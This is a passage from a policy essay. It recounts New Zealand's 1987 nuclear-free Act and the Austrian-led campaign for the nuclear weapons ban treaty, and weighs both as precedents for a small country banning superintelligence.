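New Zealand has already kept one ban through a long dispute with the United States, its most powerful ally, although the penalties in that case were military and diplomatic. Its nuclear-free Act of 1987 prohibited nuclear weapons, which nobody in the country had, and visits by nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships, which the United States wanted to make. No other Western-allied state had passed such a law against warships before, according to Dewes's *Legal Challenges to Nuclear Weapons from Aotearoa/New Zealand*.

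### From protests to an Act of Parliament

The movement behind the Act formed partly in opposition to French nuclear testing in the South Pacific. Dewes recounts that public campaigns pushed successive governments toward a more independent foreign policy, and that New Zealand challenged the French atmospheric tests at the International Court of Justice in 1973. The Labour government of the time also declined to invite nuclear-powered American ships, according to *Nuclear-free 1980s*, from the official encyclopedia Te Ara.

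Later governments let the ships back in. NZHistory's *Events In History* records that protesters met the nuclear-powered cruiser USS Texas on land and at sea when it came to Auckland in August 1983. By the end of 1984, nearly 40 towns and boroughs had declared themselves nuclear-free. Borough councils had no say over where the US Navy sailed, so these declarations were symbolic, much as a superintelligence ban would be in a country with no AI developer. But they were part of a broad movement. The Disarmament and Security Centre's *History of NZ legislation* counts 350 local peace groups by 1986, and lists churches, sports groups, Māori, doctors and lawyers among those involved.

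David Lange's Labour Party won the election of July 1984 on a platform that included a nuclear-free New Zealand. According to *Friendly Fire*, a history of the dispute, around three quarters of those polled supported ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty with Australia and the United States, and around three quarters opposed nuclear weapons in New Zealand harbours. If both figures are right, at least half the public held both views. Lange told the Americans that New Zealand could keep nuclear weapons out and stay in ANZUS, because ship visits were a purely operational matter and nuclear weapons were not essential to the treaty.

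The US Navy's policy was to neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. In late 1984 the United States asked to send the USS Buchanan, a destroyer in service since 1962, to New Zealand. The ship could fire nuclear anti-submarine rockets but probably carried none, and American officials thought it might attract little attention, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*.

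New Zealand's own officials advised that the Buchanan was "most unlikely" to be nuclear-armed. This did not satisfy the deputy prime minister, Geoffrey Palmer, who told The Spinoff for *‘Turd in a punchbowl’* that the advice was inherently ambiguous. Senior Labour figures, including the party's president, organised many faxes opposing the visit, the NZ Herald later reported. Lange hoped for a ship that plainly could not carry nuclear weapons, but the Americans offered only the Buchanan. The government refused it on 4 February 1985. Lange recalled that its arrival "would be seen as a surrender", whatever it carried.

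Within days the United States cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand. That July, French agents sank the Greenpeace protest ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland. The bombing was unrelated to American ships, but NZHistory credits it with galvanising the whole anti-nuclear movement. Anyone who treats New Zealand as a model for other campaigns has to allow for this luck, since those campaigns cannot count on a similar attack by an ally.

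*Full text of nuclear-free N.Z. Bill*, in the newspaper archive Papers Past, shows that the government introduced its bill in December 1985. The United States formally suspended its ANZUS obligations to New Zealand in 1986, and the Act took effect on 8 June 1987. Most of the punishment therefore came in response to the policy, before it became law. MPs already knew many of the consequences when they voted, so their vote was far stronger evidence of commitment than a vote for a ban that nobody minds.

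### What the Act prohibits

The New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987 creates a zone made up of the country's land, its internal waters (which include its harbours), its territorial sea and the airspace above them. Different sections bind different people:

| Section | Who it binds | What it prohibits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(1) | New Zealand citizens and residents inside the zone | Making, acquiring, possessing or controlling a nuclear explosive device, or helping anyone else to do so | 10 years in prison |
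| 5(2) | Citizens and residents who work for the Crown, outside the zone | The same acts | 10 years in prison |
| 6 and 7 | Anyone | Stationing, storing or testing a nuclear explosive device in the zone, or moving one over its land or internal waters | 10 years in prison |
| 8 | Anyone | Making, stationing or possessing biological weapons in the zone | 10 years in prison |
| 9 and 10 | The prime minister | Approving a visit by a foreign warship or military aircraft unless "satisfied" that it will carry no nuclear explosive device | None |
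| 11 | Any ship with nuclear propulsion | Entering internal waters | None |

The Act defines a "nuclear explosive device" as any weapon or other explosive capable of releasing nuclear energy, whether or not it is assembled. The definition excludes a missile or aircraft that can be separated from its warhead, so a bomber carrying no nuclear weapons is legal.

Sections 5 to 8 are close to a symbolic ban, because nobody in New Zealand was building or storing nuclear weapons. If the Act had contained nothing else, the United States would have had little to object to. The dispute was over ship visits, which sections 9 and 11 cover. These sections carry no criminal penalty, and section 13 preserves the legal immunity of foreign warships and their crews, so an American captain who brought a nuclear weapon into Auckland would not go to prison under the Act. The government enforces the rules on visits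 by withholding permission.

The Act has other limits. Outside the nuclear-free zone, section 5 covers only people working for the Crown, so a private citizen can take a job at an American weapons laboratory without breaking it. A country that copied this clause for AI would leave its engineers free to build superintelligence in California. Section 12 protects ships in distress, innocent passage through the territorial sea and transit through international straits, so a nuclear-armed ship can lawfully sail past New Zealand if it stays out of the harbours. Even a prosecution for possessing a nuclear weapon needs the attorney-general's consent.

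But New Zealand went further on ship visits than its neighbours had agreed to. The South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty of August 1985, which the Act brings into domestic law, requires each party to prevent nuclear weapons from being stationed on its territory. Article 5, however, lets each party decide whether foreign ships may visit its ports, so New Zealand could refuse ships that the other parties were free to admit.

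### Why the prime minister's judgement was a problem

The prime minister could judge whether a ship carried nuclear weapons from its type, its known weapons and any other available information, without the Americans saying anything. In *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant*, Kristensen says it is a widespread misperception that New Zealand demanded to know what was on each ship.

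The American policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons worked only if the host government also kept quiet. The law made that impossible, because everyone would learn whether the prime minister had admitted a ship. Admitting it in effect announced that it had no nuclear weapons on board, while turning away a conventionally powered ship would lead people to conclude that it might have some. If the US Navy asked to send ten such ships and New Zealand admitted seven, Soviet planners would have the opinion of a government friendly to the United States on all ten.

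The secrecy itself was probably not worth much. Anyone who knew a ship's specifications could work out fairly easily whether it carried nuclear weapons, according to CSIS's *Nuclear Alliances, the NPR, and the Curious Case of New Zealand*. The policy was more useful politically, because it let allied governments whose voters disliked nuclear weapons receive American ships without admitting what was on them. An ally that insisted on judging publicly whether a ship carried nuclear weapons threatened this arrangement everywhere, which helps explain why the United States reacted so strongly over one old destroyer.

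The test in section 9 has the same wording as in 1987, but it causes hardly any trouble now because American surface ships no longer carry nuclear weapons. The command ship USS Blue Ridge visited Wellington in May 2025, and a member of the public asked why the government had not requested verification that it was unarmed. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in *OIA 30165 US Naval ship visit May 2025* (2025), replied that the Act did not require this, since officials make their own assessment from a range of sources.

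### What New Zealand lost and kept

Accounts differ on how much intelligence New Zealand lost access to. Cronic writes in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* that the United States ended all intelligence sharing and joint naval exercises. *US and New Zealand*, a March 1985 commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, says the United States withheld only some intelligence and pulled out of four naval exercises, and calls these measures mild. NZHistory describes the ties that were cut as "visible", so some cooperation may have continued out of public view.

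The military losses lasted longer than that commentary implied. The navy lost training with Canada as well as the United States, according to the Navy Museum, and its ships could not use American military bases. The United States reclassified New Zealand as a friend instead of an ally, and any military cooperation needed a special waiver. Secretary of State George Shultz confirmed that the American security guarantee no longer applied. Te Ara reports that critics at home thought the armed forces had suffered from lack of training and that the breach had complicated relations with Australia. Supporters thought the country had gained an independent foreign policy, and some wanted to be rid of American nuclear protection anyway.

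The United States never imposed trade sanctions, though American officials raised the possibility. According to Cooke (2024), *Labour’s long win on defence policy*, one of Reagan's staff told reporters in 1985 that New Zealand's trade access would suffer, and a text in the files of the Reagan Library links the country's trade benefits to its closed ports. But Reagan still considered New Zealand a friendly country and avoided economic retaliation. The American share of New Zealand's imports and exports was higher in 1990 than in 1984, and American investors bought into its telephone company and its railways. Trade did not collapse, though it might have grown even faster without the dispute.

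This offers limited reassurance to a small country considering a superintelligence ban. American leaders in the 1980s kept their military dispute with New Zealand separate from trade, whereas President Trump threatens tariffs over technology rules. New Zealand accepted the loss of a military alliance in 1985, but in 2025 it dropped its digital tax, partly because of concern about the American reaction, though the tax, unlike the nuclear-free policy, had no mass movement behind it.

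### Whether other countries followed

American officials cared much less about New Zealand's harbours than about those of other allies. Declassified CIA and National Security Council papers cited by Cronic describe a country of little strategic importance to the US military, but whose example might spread to allies that mattered more. If Australia had gone nuclear-free, for instance, the United States would have lost an important foothold in the Indian Ocean. Leslie Gelb, a former State Department official, wrote at the time that unless the United States pressured its allies, "one will run away and then the next".

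The punishment was therefore partly a message to other governments. In the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling*, an Australian recalls that the Americans were worried about Australia and especially Japan, and that cutting off New Zealand was enough to warn both. Neither country passed a similar law. Japan officially refused nuclear weapons in its harbours, but hundreds of American ships came in without declaring what they carried, the Los Angeles Times reported in 1991 in *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*. Australia still officially "understands and respects" the American policy of silence, which Scappatura and Tanter (2026) examine in *Performing Fealty in a Nuclear Alliance*.

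This evidence is both encouraging and discouraging for a small country hoping to be copied. The United States would not have worried about imitation unless a small state's example could spread. But the same worry led it to punish New Zealand as a warning to others, which it could do with little loss because it did not need New Zealand's ports. It would have lost more by punishing a larger ally.

New Zealand's government also made little effort to persuade other countries to copy its policy. Lange often said that the policy was not for export, although he argued against nuclear weapons in an Oxford Union debate in 1985. The Act's long title mentions an "active and effective contribution" to disarmament, but none of its sections requires ministers to recruit other countries, whereas the British superintelligence draft would. The government's attitude had changed by 2017, when New Zealand signed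 the TPNW. The 1980s therefore show how much influence the policy had abroad with little official help. A government that campaigned hard might have had more influence, or might have provoked a harsher response.

#### Denmark's dispute of 1988

Kristensen thinks the American strategy of containment failed, and his main evidence is Denmark. Denmark had prohibited nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime for years, and formalised the policy after a nuclear bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968. American warships still made 13 visits to five Danish ports in 1985, according to an American embassy statement preserved in Papers Past. Palmer had claimed that Denmark's policy was the same as New Zealand's, but the embassy disagreed. *N.Z., Danish nuclear policies differ*, a 1986 newspaper report, explained that Denmark never required its prime minister to judge individual ships.

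In April 1988 the Danish parliament voted to have the government remind visiting captains of the country's policy, without requiring them to reply. *The 1988 National Election*, on Kristensen's website Nukestrat, describes how the Danish government, which opposed the resolution, worked with its allies to make the consequences look serious. Shultz issued a statement of deep concern "at the request of the Danish government", and NATO's secretary general and the German foreign minister also expressed concern. The Danish prime minister, Poul Schlüter, called an election.

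The election produced no clear mandate, and Schlüter's side stayed in power. His government sent foreign embassies a note restating the policy, but also said it respected the American practice of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. The new clearance letter for visiting ships omitted the word "nuclear". A month later, a destroyer certified to carry nuclear weapons docked at Aalborg.

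Denmark therefore looks like a weak case of imitation. Its policy was older than New Zealand's, and the immediate cause of the dispute was that retired American naval officers had said their ships routinely took nuclear weapons into foreign ports. New Zealand may have made such questions easier to ask. But when Danish politicians asked a much milder one, pressure from their own government and its allies kept the ships coming. Kristensen's other example, Sweden, is stronger, since its governing party decided in 1990 to enforce its existing ban. But Sweden was neutral and had no American alliance to lose.

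### Why American ships gave up their nuclear weapons

On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. These were shorter-range weapons such as bombs, depth charges and cruise missiles. Ballistic missile submarines kept their long-range missiles. Bush's decision removed the cause of the Buchanan dispute six and a half years after it began, but that does not by itself show that New Zealand's policy influenced him.

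Bush gave other reasons in the speech (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). He said that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat, and he invited the Soviet Union to match the American cuts. The Los Angeles Times traced the plan to the weeks after the failed Moscow coup that August. Bush was worried about what might happen to thousands of small Soviet warheads if the Soviet Union broke up, and he hoped that giving up American ones would persuade the Soviets to secure or destroy theirs.

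Ship visits were a lesser reason for the withdrawal. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, counted the trouble over port calls in Japan and New Zealand among the arguments for it, according to a National Security Archive briefing book (2016). The order of events gives this some support. The first plan that the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, brought to Bush concentrated on taking nuclear weapons off ships, and Bush asked for something broader. New Zealand was only one of several countries where the navy's nuclear weapons had caused political crises by then. Others included Denmark, Sweden and the Philippines.

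From 1985 to 1991, before the Soviet collapse, the United States responded to the port disputes by punishing New Zealand, and it kept its weapons at sea. Without those disputes, Bush would still have had most of his reasons for withdrawing the weapons once the Soviet Union collapsed. New Zealand's refusal probably made the decision slightly easier, and may have helped make naval weapons a high priority for withdrawal.

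Bush also hoped that the withdrawal would end New Zealand's ban. A few days before the speech, he met the new prime minister, Jim Bolger, in New York. According to the declassified transcript that Cooke quotes, Scowcroft told Bolger that the Americans would soon announce "something big" about nuclear weapons and believed the announcement would affect New Zealand's policies.

### How the ban outlasted the dispute

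Bolger led the conservative National Party and had inherited the Act from Labour. "I want to revoke the legislation," he told Bush, but he added that Labour would reverse any change when it returned to office. He may partly have been saying what Bush wanted to hear. His government made deeply contentious decisions to cut welfare benefits and introduce hospital charges, but it did not change the nuclear ban.

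A later National leader, Don Brash, reportedly told the American ambassador that the policy would be "gone by lunchtime". Labour made his remark public in 2004, and Cooke thinks it helped Brash lose the next election. His successor, John Key, ruled out changing the law. The Act seems to have survived because voters would punish anyone who tried to change it, which is the domestic penalty Fearon describes when a government ties its hands. A superintelligence ban that passed quietly, with no movement behind it, would lack this protection.

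The United States eventually relaxed its position, though New Zealand had not changed the law. In 2012 Leon Panetta became the first US defense secretary to visit in 30 years, and he eased the restrictions on New Zealand's ships. In 2016 Key approved a visit by the destroyer USS Sampson, the first American warship to come since the dispute began. A country may therefore be able to outlast a great power's anger if it can wait three decades, but that would be little use against superintelligence if developers are likely to build it within a few years.

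Section 11 could still cause trouble because it applies to any nuclear-powered ship, whatever its weapons or owner. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its security pact with Britain and the United States. They will carry no nuclear weapons, but they could not visit a New Zealand port, and the Act gives the prime minister no power to make an exception. *Neither Confirm nor Deny* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2025) reports that the US Navy is also bringing back a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which challenges its long-standing public statements on the subject. New Zealand can avoid that argument, since section 11 already keeps out every American submarine.

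The Act's clause on nuclear-powered ships has lasted because nuclear propulsion is easy to define and hard to hide. Nobody disputes whether a submarine has a reactor, but a legal definition of superintelligence written in 2026 might need revision within a year.

### What a small country could refuse in AI

The US Navy had to ask permission before a ship entered a New Zealand harbour. Each request named a ship and a date, so a refusal was a public event. An AI company does not need New Zealand's permission to train a model in Texas, so the government would have no similar request to refuse.

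The closest equivalent is probably a data centre. Datagrid had to apply for consent to build one in Southland, and a ban could let the government approve one only if it was satisfied that nobody would use it for prohibited training. This could create the same difficulty as section 9, because AI companies often keep their training runs secret. The company would have to reveal enough to satisfy the government or build elsewhere.

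However, frontier AI companies could easily go elsewhere. The US Navy operated worldwide and relied on dozens of countries to admit its ships, so one refusal threatened a system it needed. AI companies depend much less on small host countries, because most computing power is already in the United States and China. A refusal in Southland would matter to them mainly if many other countries also refused, or if power shortages at home forced them to build much more abroad.

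A government could also refuse to buy or admit models from a company that was trying to build superintelligence. The company would be more likely to take notice if the country were a large market. The consequences of turning away the USS Buchanan fell mostly on New Zealand's armed forces, and daily life and trade went on much as before. Refusing frontier models would make ordinary work harder across the country.

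## A ban by treaty without the major powers: Austria and nuclear weapons

Like New Zealand, Austria had no nuclear weapons and had banned them at home. New Zealand did little to promote its ban abroad, but Austria spent years persuading other governments to write a ban into international law.

### A constitutional ban that disturbed nobody

Austria's ban grew out of a dispute over nuclear power. In a 1978 referendum, voters narrowly rejected opening a nuclear power station already built at Zwentendorf. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) traces Austrian nuclear policy to that vote. Parliament banned nuclear power the same year, and in 1999 it replaced that law with a constitutional act that also banned nuclear weapons.

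Austria's Federal Constitutional Act for a Nonnuclear Austria (1999) has five short articles. It forbids anyone to manufacture, store, transport, test or use nuclear weapons in the country, or to set up facilities for stationing them. It also forbids nuclear power stations and most movement of fissile material. Unlike New Zealand's Act, it does not set prison terms or require a minister to judge particular ships or aircraft.

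The weapons clause seems to have attracted little notice abroad. Austria is landlocked and neutral, so no ally was asking to bring nuclear weapons in. It had also long been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids every other member to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VI commits all members to pursue disarmament.

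Austria's weapons clause was a symbolic ban, which probably makes it the closest precedent for a superintelligence ban in a country with no AI developer. There is little sign that the clause influenced other governments, and Austria became influential fifteen years later, through diplomacy.

### Three conferences and a pledge

NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty. In 2010 they expressed by consensus their "deep concern" about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. They also adopted an action plan that raised hopes of disarmament, but little disarmament followed. At the launch of his insider's history of what came next, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt said this disappointment gave impetus to a new approach, according to *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons* (2021), a summary of the event by the Vienna research centre VCDNP.

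Norway hosted a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013. Mexico hosted another in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria held the third in Vienna that December. Officials from 158 states came to Vienna, according to *Austria*, a country profile by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). At the conferences, experts described what a nuclear explosion would do to people, the climate and agriculture, and recounted occasions when governments had come close to using the weapons. Governments did not negotiate anything at these meetings.

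At the end of the Vienna meeting, the Austrian government issued a pledge in its own name, so it did not need anyone else's agreement. It promised to "identify and pursue effective measures to fill the legal gap". The gap was that treaties explicitly banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. Austria also promised to work with other governments, the Red Cross and campaigners to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons.

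The Pledge did not explicitly call for a new treaty to fill the gap. Baum (2015), a researcher on global catastrophes, wrote that it "presumably" meant one, but noted that the Pledge also promised to work within the NPT and called for interim steps, such as keeping warheads on lower alert. This breadth probably made the Pledge easier to sign. A campaigner writing for the European Leadership Network counted at least 42 states at Vienna that were ready to join a process to ban the weapons. ICAN counts 127 states that eventually endorsed the Pledge, while the European Leadership Network's short biography of Alexander Kmentt gives 135.

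Other governments could sign the Pledge, which gave it an advantage over a domestic law. Other countries cannot join New Zealand's 1987 Act, for example, and can only pass their own versions. A small state that wanted other governments to join it in opposing superintelligence could also publish a pledge quickly, and it would learn fairly soon whether any were interested.

### From the Pledge to a treaty

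The General Assembly set up a working group, open to all UN members, which met in Geneva in 2016. That August the group voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend that negotiations begin in 2017. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then initiated General Assembly resolution 71/258, which called for talks on a "legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons". The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

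Most European governments were either strong supporters or opponents of the resolution, but Finland, the Netherlands and Switzerland abstained, according to Shirobokova (2017). The Swiss and the Dutch took part in the talks anyway.

Costa Rica presided over the negotiations in New York. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the resulting treaty, the TPNW. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty prohibits its members from developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also requires them to help victims of nuclear use and testing. Austria was the ninth state to ratify or accede, in May 2018, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

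Support generally shrank as the commitment became more demanding:

| Step | Date | States in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement of concern about humanitarian consequences | 2015 | 159 | Kmentt |
| General Assembly resolution 70/47, on the same subject | December 2015 | 144 | International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent |
| Endorsing the Austrian Pledge | From December 2014 | 127 | ICAN |
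| Voting to start negotiations | December 2016 | 113 | General Assembly vote |
| Voting for the finished treaty | July 2017 | 122 | ICAN |
| Joining the treaty as a full party | By November 2026 | 75 | allAfrica |

The treaty has fewer than half as many members as the 2015 statement had signatories. A campaign against superintelligence should expect a similar decline, so a long list of governments worried about AI would be weak evidence of how many would accept a binding ban. Most of the TPNW's members also gave up very little by joining, since the NPT already barred them from having nuclear weapons. In that respect the treaty resembles a symbolic ban that many countries passed together.

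### How the weaker side got its treaty

For decades governments had discussed nuclear weapons mainly in terms of deterrence, or preventing attack by threatening retaliation. Officials from nuclear-armed states could claim to know more about this than an Austrian or Mexican diplomat, and much of that knowledge was secret. The conferences instead covered what would happen after an explosion and whether anyone would be able to treat the survivors, questions that doctors, relief workers and climate scientists could answer in public.

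The change of subject also gave distant countries a reason to take part. If a nuclear war could ruin harvests in countries that were not fighting, those countries had a security interest in preventing it. Kmentt argues in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (2021) that the nuclear states never answered the findings in any detail and criticised a possible ban treaty instead.

A small state could make much the same argument about superintelligence, because it would bear the risk of losing control without any say in whether it is built. But Hiroshima, Nagasaki and decades of testing had already shown what nuclear weapons do, and survivors could testify about it. The conferences publicised and extended that knowledge, whereas speakers at a conference on superintelligence could present only forecasts.

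#### Leaving the rooms where one state could say no

The usual forums for nuclear disarmament, the NPT reviews and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The humanitarian conferences ran in parallel with both, as Chatham House's *The Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* describes. When supporters needed an official mandate to negotiate, they went to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have five of the 193 votes.

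The drawback of this choice was that opponents who could not block the text had less reason to help write it, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away. The negotiators did not have to weaken the prohibition to satisfy them, but nobody in the room could speak for a country that would have to dismantle its arsenal. In the interview *The Humanitarian Case for Banning Nuclear Weapons* (Giacomo, 2022), Kmentt says that the treaty deliberately leaves the details of elimination until such a country is ready to join.

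Countries could negotiate a superintelligence ban the same way. Any UN member could propose a resolution to start negotiations, whether or not it had banned superintelligence at home. The United States could vote against the resolution and refuse to attend the negotiations, but it would have no veto. The result might well be a strongly worded treaty that neither the United States nor China joined.

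#### Choosing partners

Austria and its allies worked closely with ICAN and the Red Cross. ICAN urged governments to support a ban and organised campaigners around the conferences. The Red Cross had experience of relief work and long-standing authority on the laws of war. Austria also gave money to anti-nuclear groups.

The six countries in the core group came from Europe, Latin America and Africa, and several had unusually good credentials on disarmament. South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Ireland had proposed the UN resolution that led to the NPT, and Mexico had led the campaign to make Latin America a nuclear-free zone. New Zealand was not in the core group that ICAN lists, but it delivered joint statements on humanitarian consequences for a large number of countries at the General Assembly in 2013 and 2014.

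A coalition against superintelligence could match the geographic spread of the nuclear ban coalition and some of its members' credentials. But no country could speak with the authority of South Africa, which gave up its own nuclear weapons, because nobody has built a superintelligence and given it up. The nearest substitute might be a country that had turned away a profitable AI project because of the risk.

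### How much of this was Austria's doing

Austrians sometimes take much of the credit for the treaty. *Five Years of the Nuclear Weapons Ban*, on the Vienna news site Vindobona, calls it "a diplomatic tour de force by Austria". Kmentt describes the work of a small group of states, activists and academics. According to VCDNP's summary, he highlighted Norway's early leadership, and Austria, Norway and Mexico together pushed for an earlier UN working group, which met in 2013. He also gives some credit to the nuclear-armed states, whose hostility and refusal to discuss the consequences of nuclear war mobilised governments that might otherwise have done less.

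Kmentt organised the Vienna conference and developed the Pledge, so he has an interest in how people remember both. *The Diplomacy of Resistance* (Ritchie and Egeland, 2018), an academic account, puts less weight on any one country. It describes the initiative as a transnational movement and attributes its methods to its members' weakness. Governments that could not coerce the nuclear states used UN institutions and changed the terms of the debate. The coalition held together because countries with different complaints about the nuclear order could all work toward the same treaty. This account is more independent than Kmentt's, though Ritchie later wrote an article with him.

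Historians still argue over the initiative's original purpose. Egeland's *Oslo's "New Track"*, a study of Norwegian diplomacy from 2005 to 2013, reports that some revisionists believe the initiative did not aim to ban nuclear weapons until radicals hijacked it to shame the Western nuclear powers. If they are right, Austria, Mexico and the campaigners changed the purpose of an initiative that Norway had started. Norway changed government in October 2013 and, as a NATO member, later voted against the negotiations.

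The Pledge is Austria's clearest individual contribution, but the Mexican chair at Nayarit had called for a legally binding instrument ten months earlier. Mexico or Ireland might have produced a similar document if Austria hadn't. Austria probably sped up the treaty and widened its support, which is a considerable achievement for a country of about nine million people, but there would probably have been a treaty without it.

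Austria kept spending money and diplomatic time after the treaty was finished. In June 2022 it hosted the first meeting of the treaty's members and, the day before, a conference for 800 delegates on the consequences of nuclear weapons. It also paid the University of York to review the latest science, according to Austria's own account in the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Report on pledge*. This work showed Austria's conviction more clearly than the 1999 law did, because it took more money and effort.

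Despite years of steady work, votes for the Austrian-led resolution on humanitarian consequences fell from 144 in 2015 to 136 in 2023.

### The case against the negotiations

The United States, Britain and France refused to take part in the negotiations and announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join the treaty.

#### Security

The three governments said the treaty disregarded the international security environment. In their view, deterrence had helped prevent war between major powers for more than seventy years, and a ban did nothing about the threats that make countries want nuclear weapons. Allies such as Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear protection, and under a ban they could lose it without their enemies giving up anything. Baum supported the Pledge but saw some truth in the complaint that a purely humanitarian approach neglects reasons not to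 rush disarmament. He thought rapid cuts could shift the balance of power dangerously.

Kmentt replies that countries without nuclear weapons have security interests too, because the effects of a nuclear war would reach them. He adds that many of them don't rely on nuclear weapons even though they face threats at least as serious as those facing the countries that do. This is a good answer to the charge that supporters ignored security, but it leaves open what would protect South Korea from North Korea if American deterrence ended.

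Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did not settle the argument. Kmentt saw President Putin's nuclear threats as a sign that deterrence is fragile. Finland, which had abstained on the negotiations in 2016, responded to the war by joining NATO, a nuclear alliance.

Opponents of a superintelligence ban would make a similar argument about falling behind China. Their argument would be weaker if Sobel is right that nobody knows how to control such a system, because a government cannot rely for protection on something it does not control. But many opponents dispute Sobel's claim.

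#### Division and distraction

In July 2017 the State Department called the treaty a distraction at best, and said that at worst it would deepen political divisions. The concern was that NPT members would split into two camps and stop cooperating on practical measures. Germany had argued in 2016 that effective disarmament was unrealistic without engaging the states that have nuclear weapons.

Kmentt answers that the treaty could not distract the nuclear states from disarmament steps they were not taking. He also finds the argument about division circular, since the treaty is divisive only because the nuclear states object to it. He says they had boycotted the conferences and the negotiations, which is slightly too sweeping because the United States and Britain attended the Vienna conference. Supporters also share some responsibility for the split, because they went ahead knowing that the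 nuclear states would reject a ban.

There is little evidence, though, that the treaty has damaged the NPT. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reported that the NPT's 2026 review was the third in a row to end without agreement. But the first failure came in 2015, before negotiations on the TPNW began, and Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, during its war in Ukraine.

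Kmentt's best argument may rest on Article VI of the NPT, in which the nuclear-weapon states had already promised to pursue disarmament. He presents the ban as a way to carry out that promise. Supporters could therefore accuse those states of breaking their word. A small country campaigning against superintelligence would have no comparable promise to hold the United States or China to, so it would first have to persuade them that they had any obligation.

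#### Verification

Critics also complained that the treaty does not explain how inspectors would verify the destruction of a nuclear arsenal, and that its inspection standards for states without nuclear weapons are too low. A nuclear-armed state can either eliminate its weapons before joining, as South Africa did with the NPT, and have this verified, or join first and then eliminate them under an agreed plan. In both cases, the treaty leaves many of the procedures to be decided later.

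The TPNW preserves whatever inspection agreements countries without nuclear weapons already have with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most states have accepted the agency's stricter standard, the Additional Protocol, and Kmentt says that the TPNW makes it binding for them. Countries that have not accepted it must meet the same minimum as under the NPT. The TPNW's inspection requirements for these countries are therefore at least as strong as those of the NPT, the treaty its critics were defending.

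Kmentt also points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification provisions and that nobody disputes its validity. But the Soviet Union joined that convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which shows that a valid treaty can still fail to detect cheating. Small states could postpone verification in a superintelligence treaty too, but they would eventually need help with it from the countries that host the largest data centres.

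#### Unequal pressure

Another objection is that a ban puts more pressure on democracies than on autocracies, because campaigners can protest in London but not in Pyongyang. Kmentt replies that the treaty opposes the weapons and not any particular country, but concedes most of the objection by adding that open societies naturally argue more about such things. A small country's superintelligence ban would probably also cause more debate in Washington and London than in Beijing.

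### Who belongs to the treaty now

The TPNW held its first Review Conference at the UN in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then it had 75 full members, and another 26 countries had signed without ratifying, together a majority of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor have the NATO countries, Australia, Japan or South Korea, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

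The treaty has 75 members, more than the one-third of countries at which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a norm may begin to spread rapidly, but no rush to join has followed. Membership has grown by about four countries a year since the fiftieth ratification in October 2020, and 47 fewer countries have joined than voted for the text.

The conference ended with a political declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus. Jiji Press, in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), quoted the declaration as rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts". The declaration also expressed alarm that governments were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals.

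The most practical decision was to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, though governments postponed a trust fund to pay for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported. Treaty members can do this work without the nuclear-armed states. Small states that banned superintelligence by treaty would at first have less to do on their own, because there would be no victims to help or test sites to clean up. They could recruit more members and pay for research on verification while they waited for the United States and China.

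## Whether bans constrain states that refuse them

The members of the nuclear ban treaty can recruit new members and fund research for decades without removing a single warhead. A small country's ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness unless losing legitimacy constrains the countries able to build it (premise 4).

A ban can have weak or strong effects on a state that refuses it. It may only lead the government to start justifying something it used to do without comment. It can also lead banks to refuse loans, allies to refuse to store a weapon, or friendly governments to vote against the state at the UN. Under enough pressure, the government may change its conduct, perhaps by ending exports or leaving the weapon in storage during a war. The strongest effect is that the government destroys the weapons it has and stops making more.

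Changing only how governments talk about superintelligence would not reduce the danger, since a system would be just as dangerous if the government that built it were apologetic. Higher costs would help if they slowed the work. Removing the danger would require every capable developer to stop.

### Nuclear arsenals since the ban

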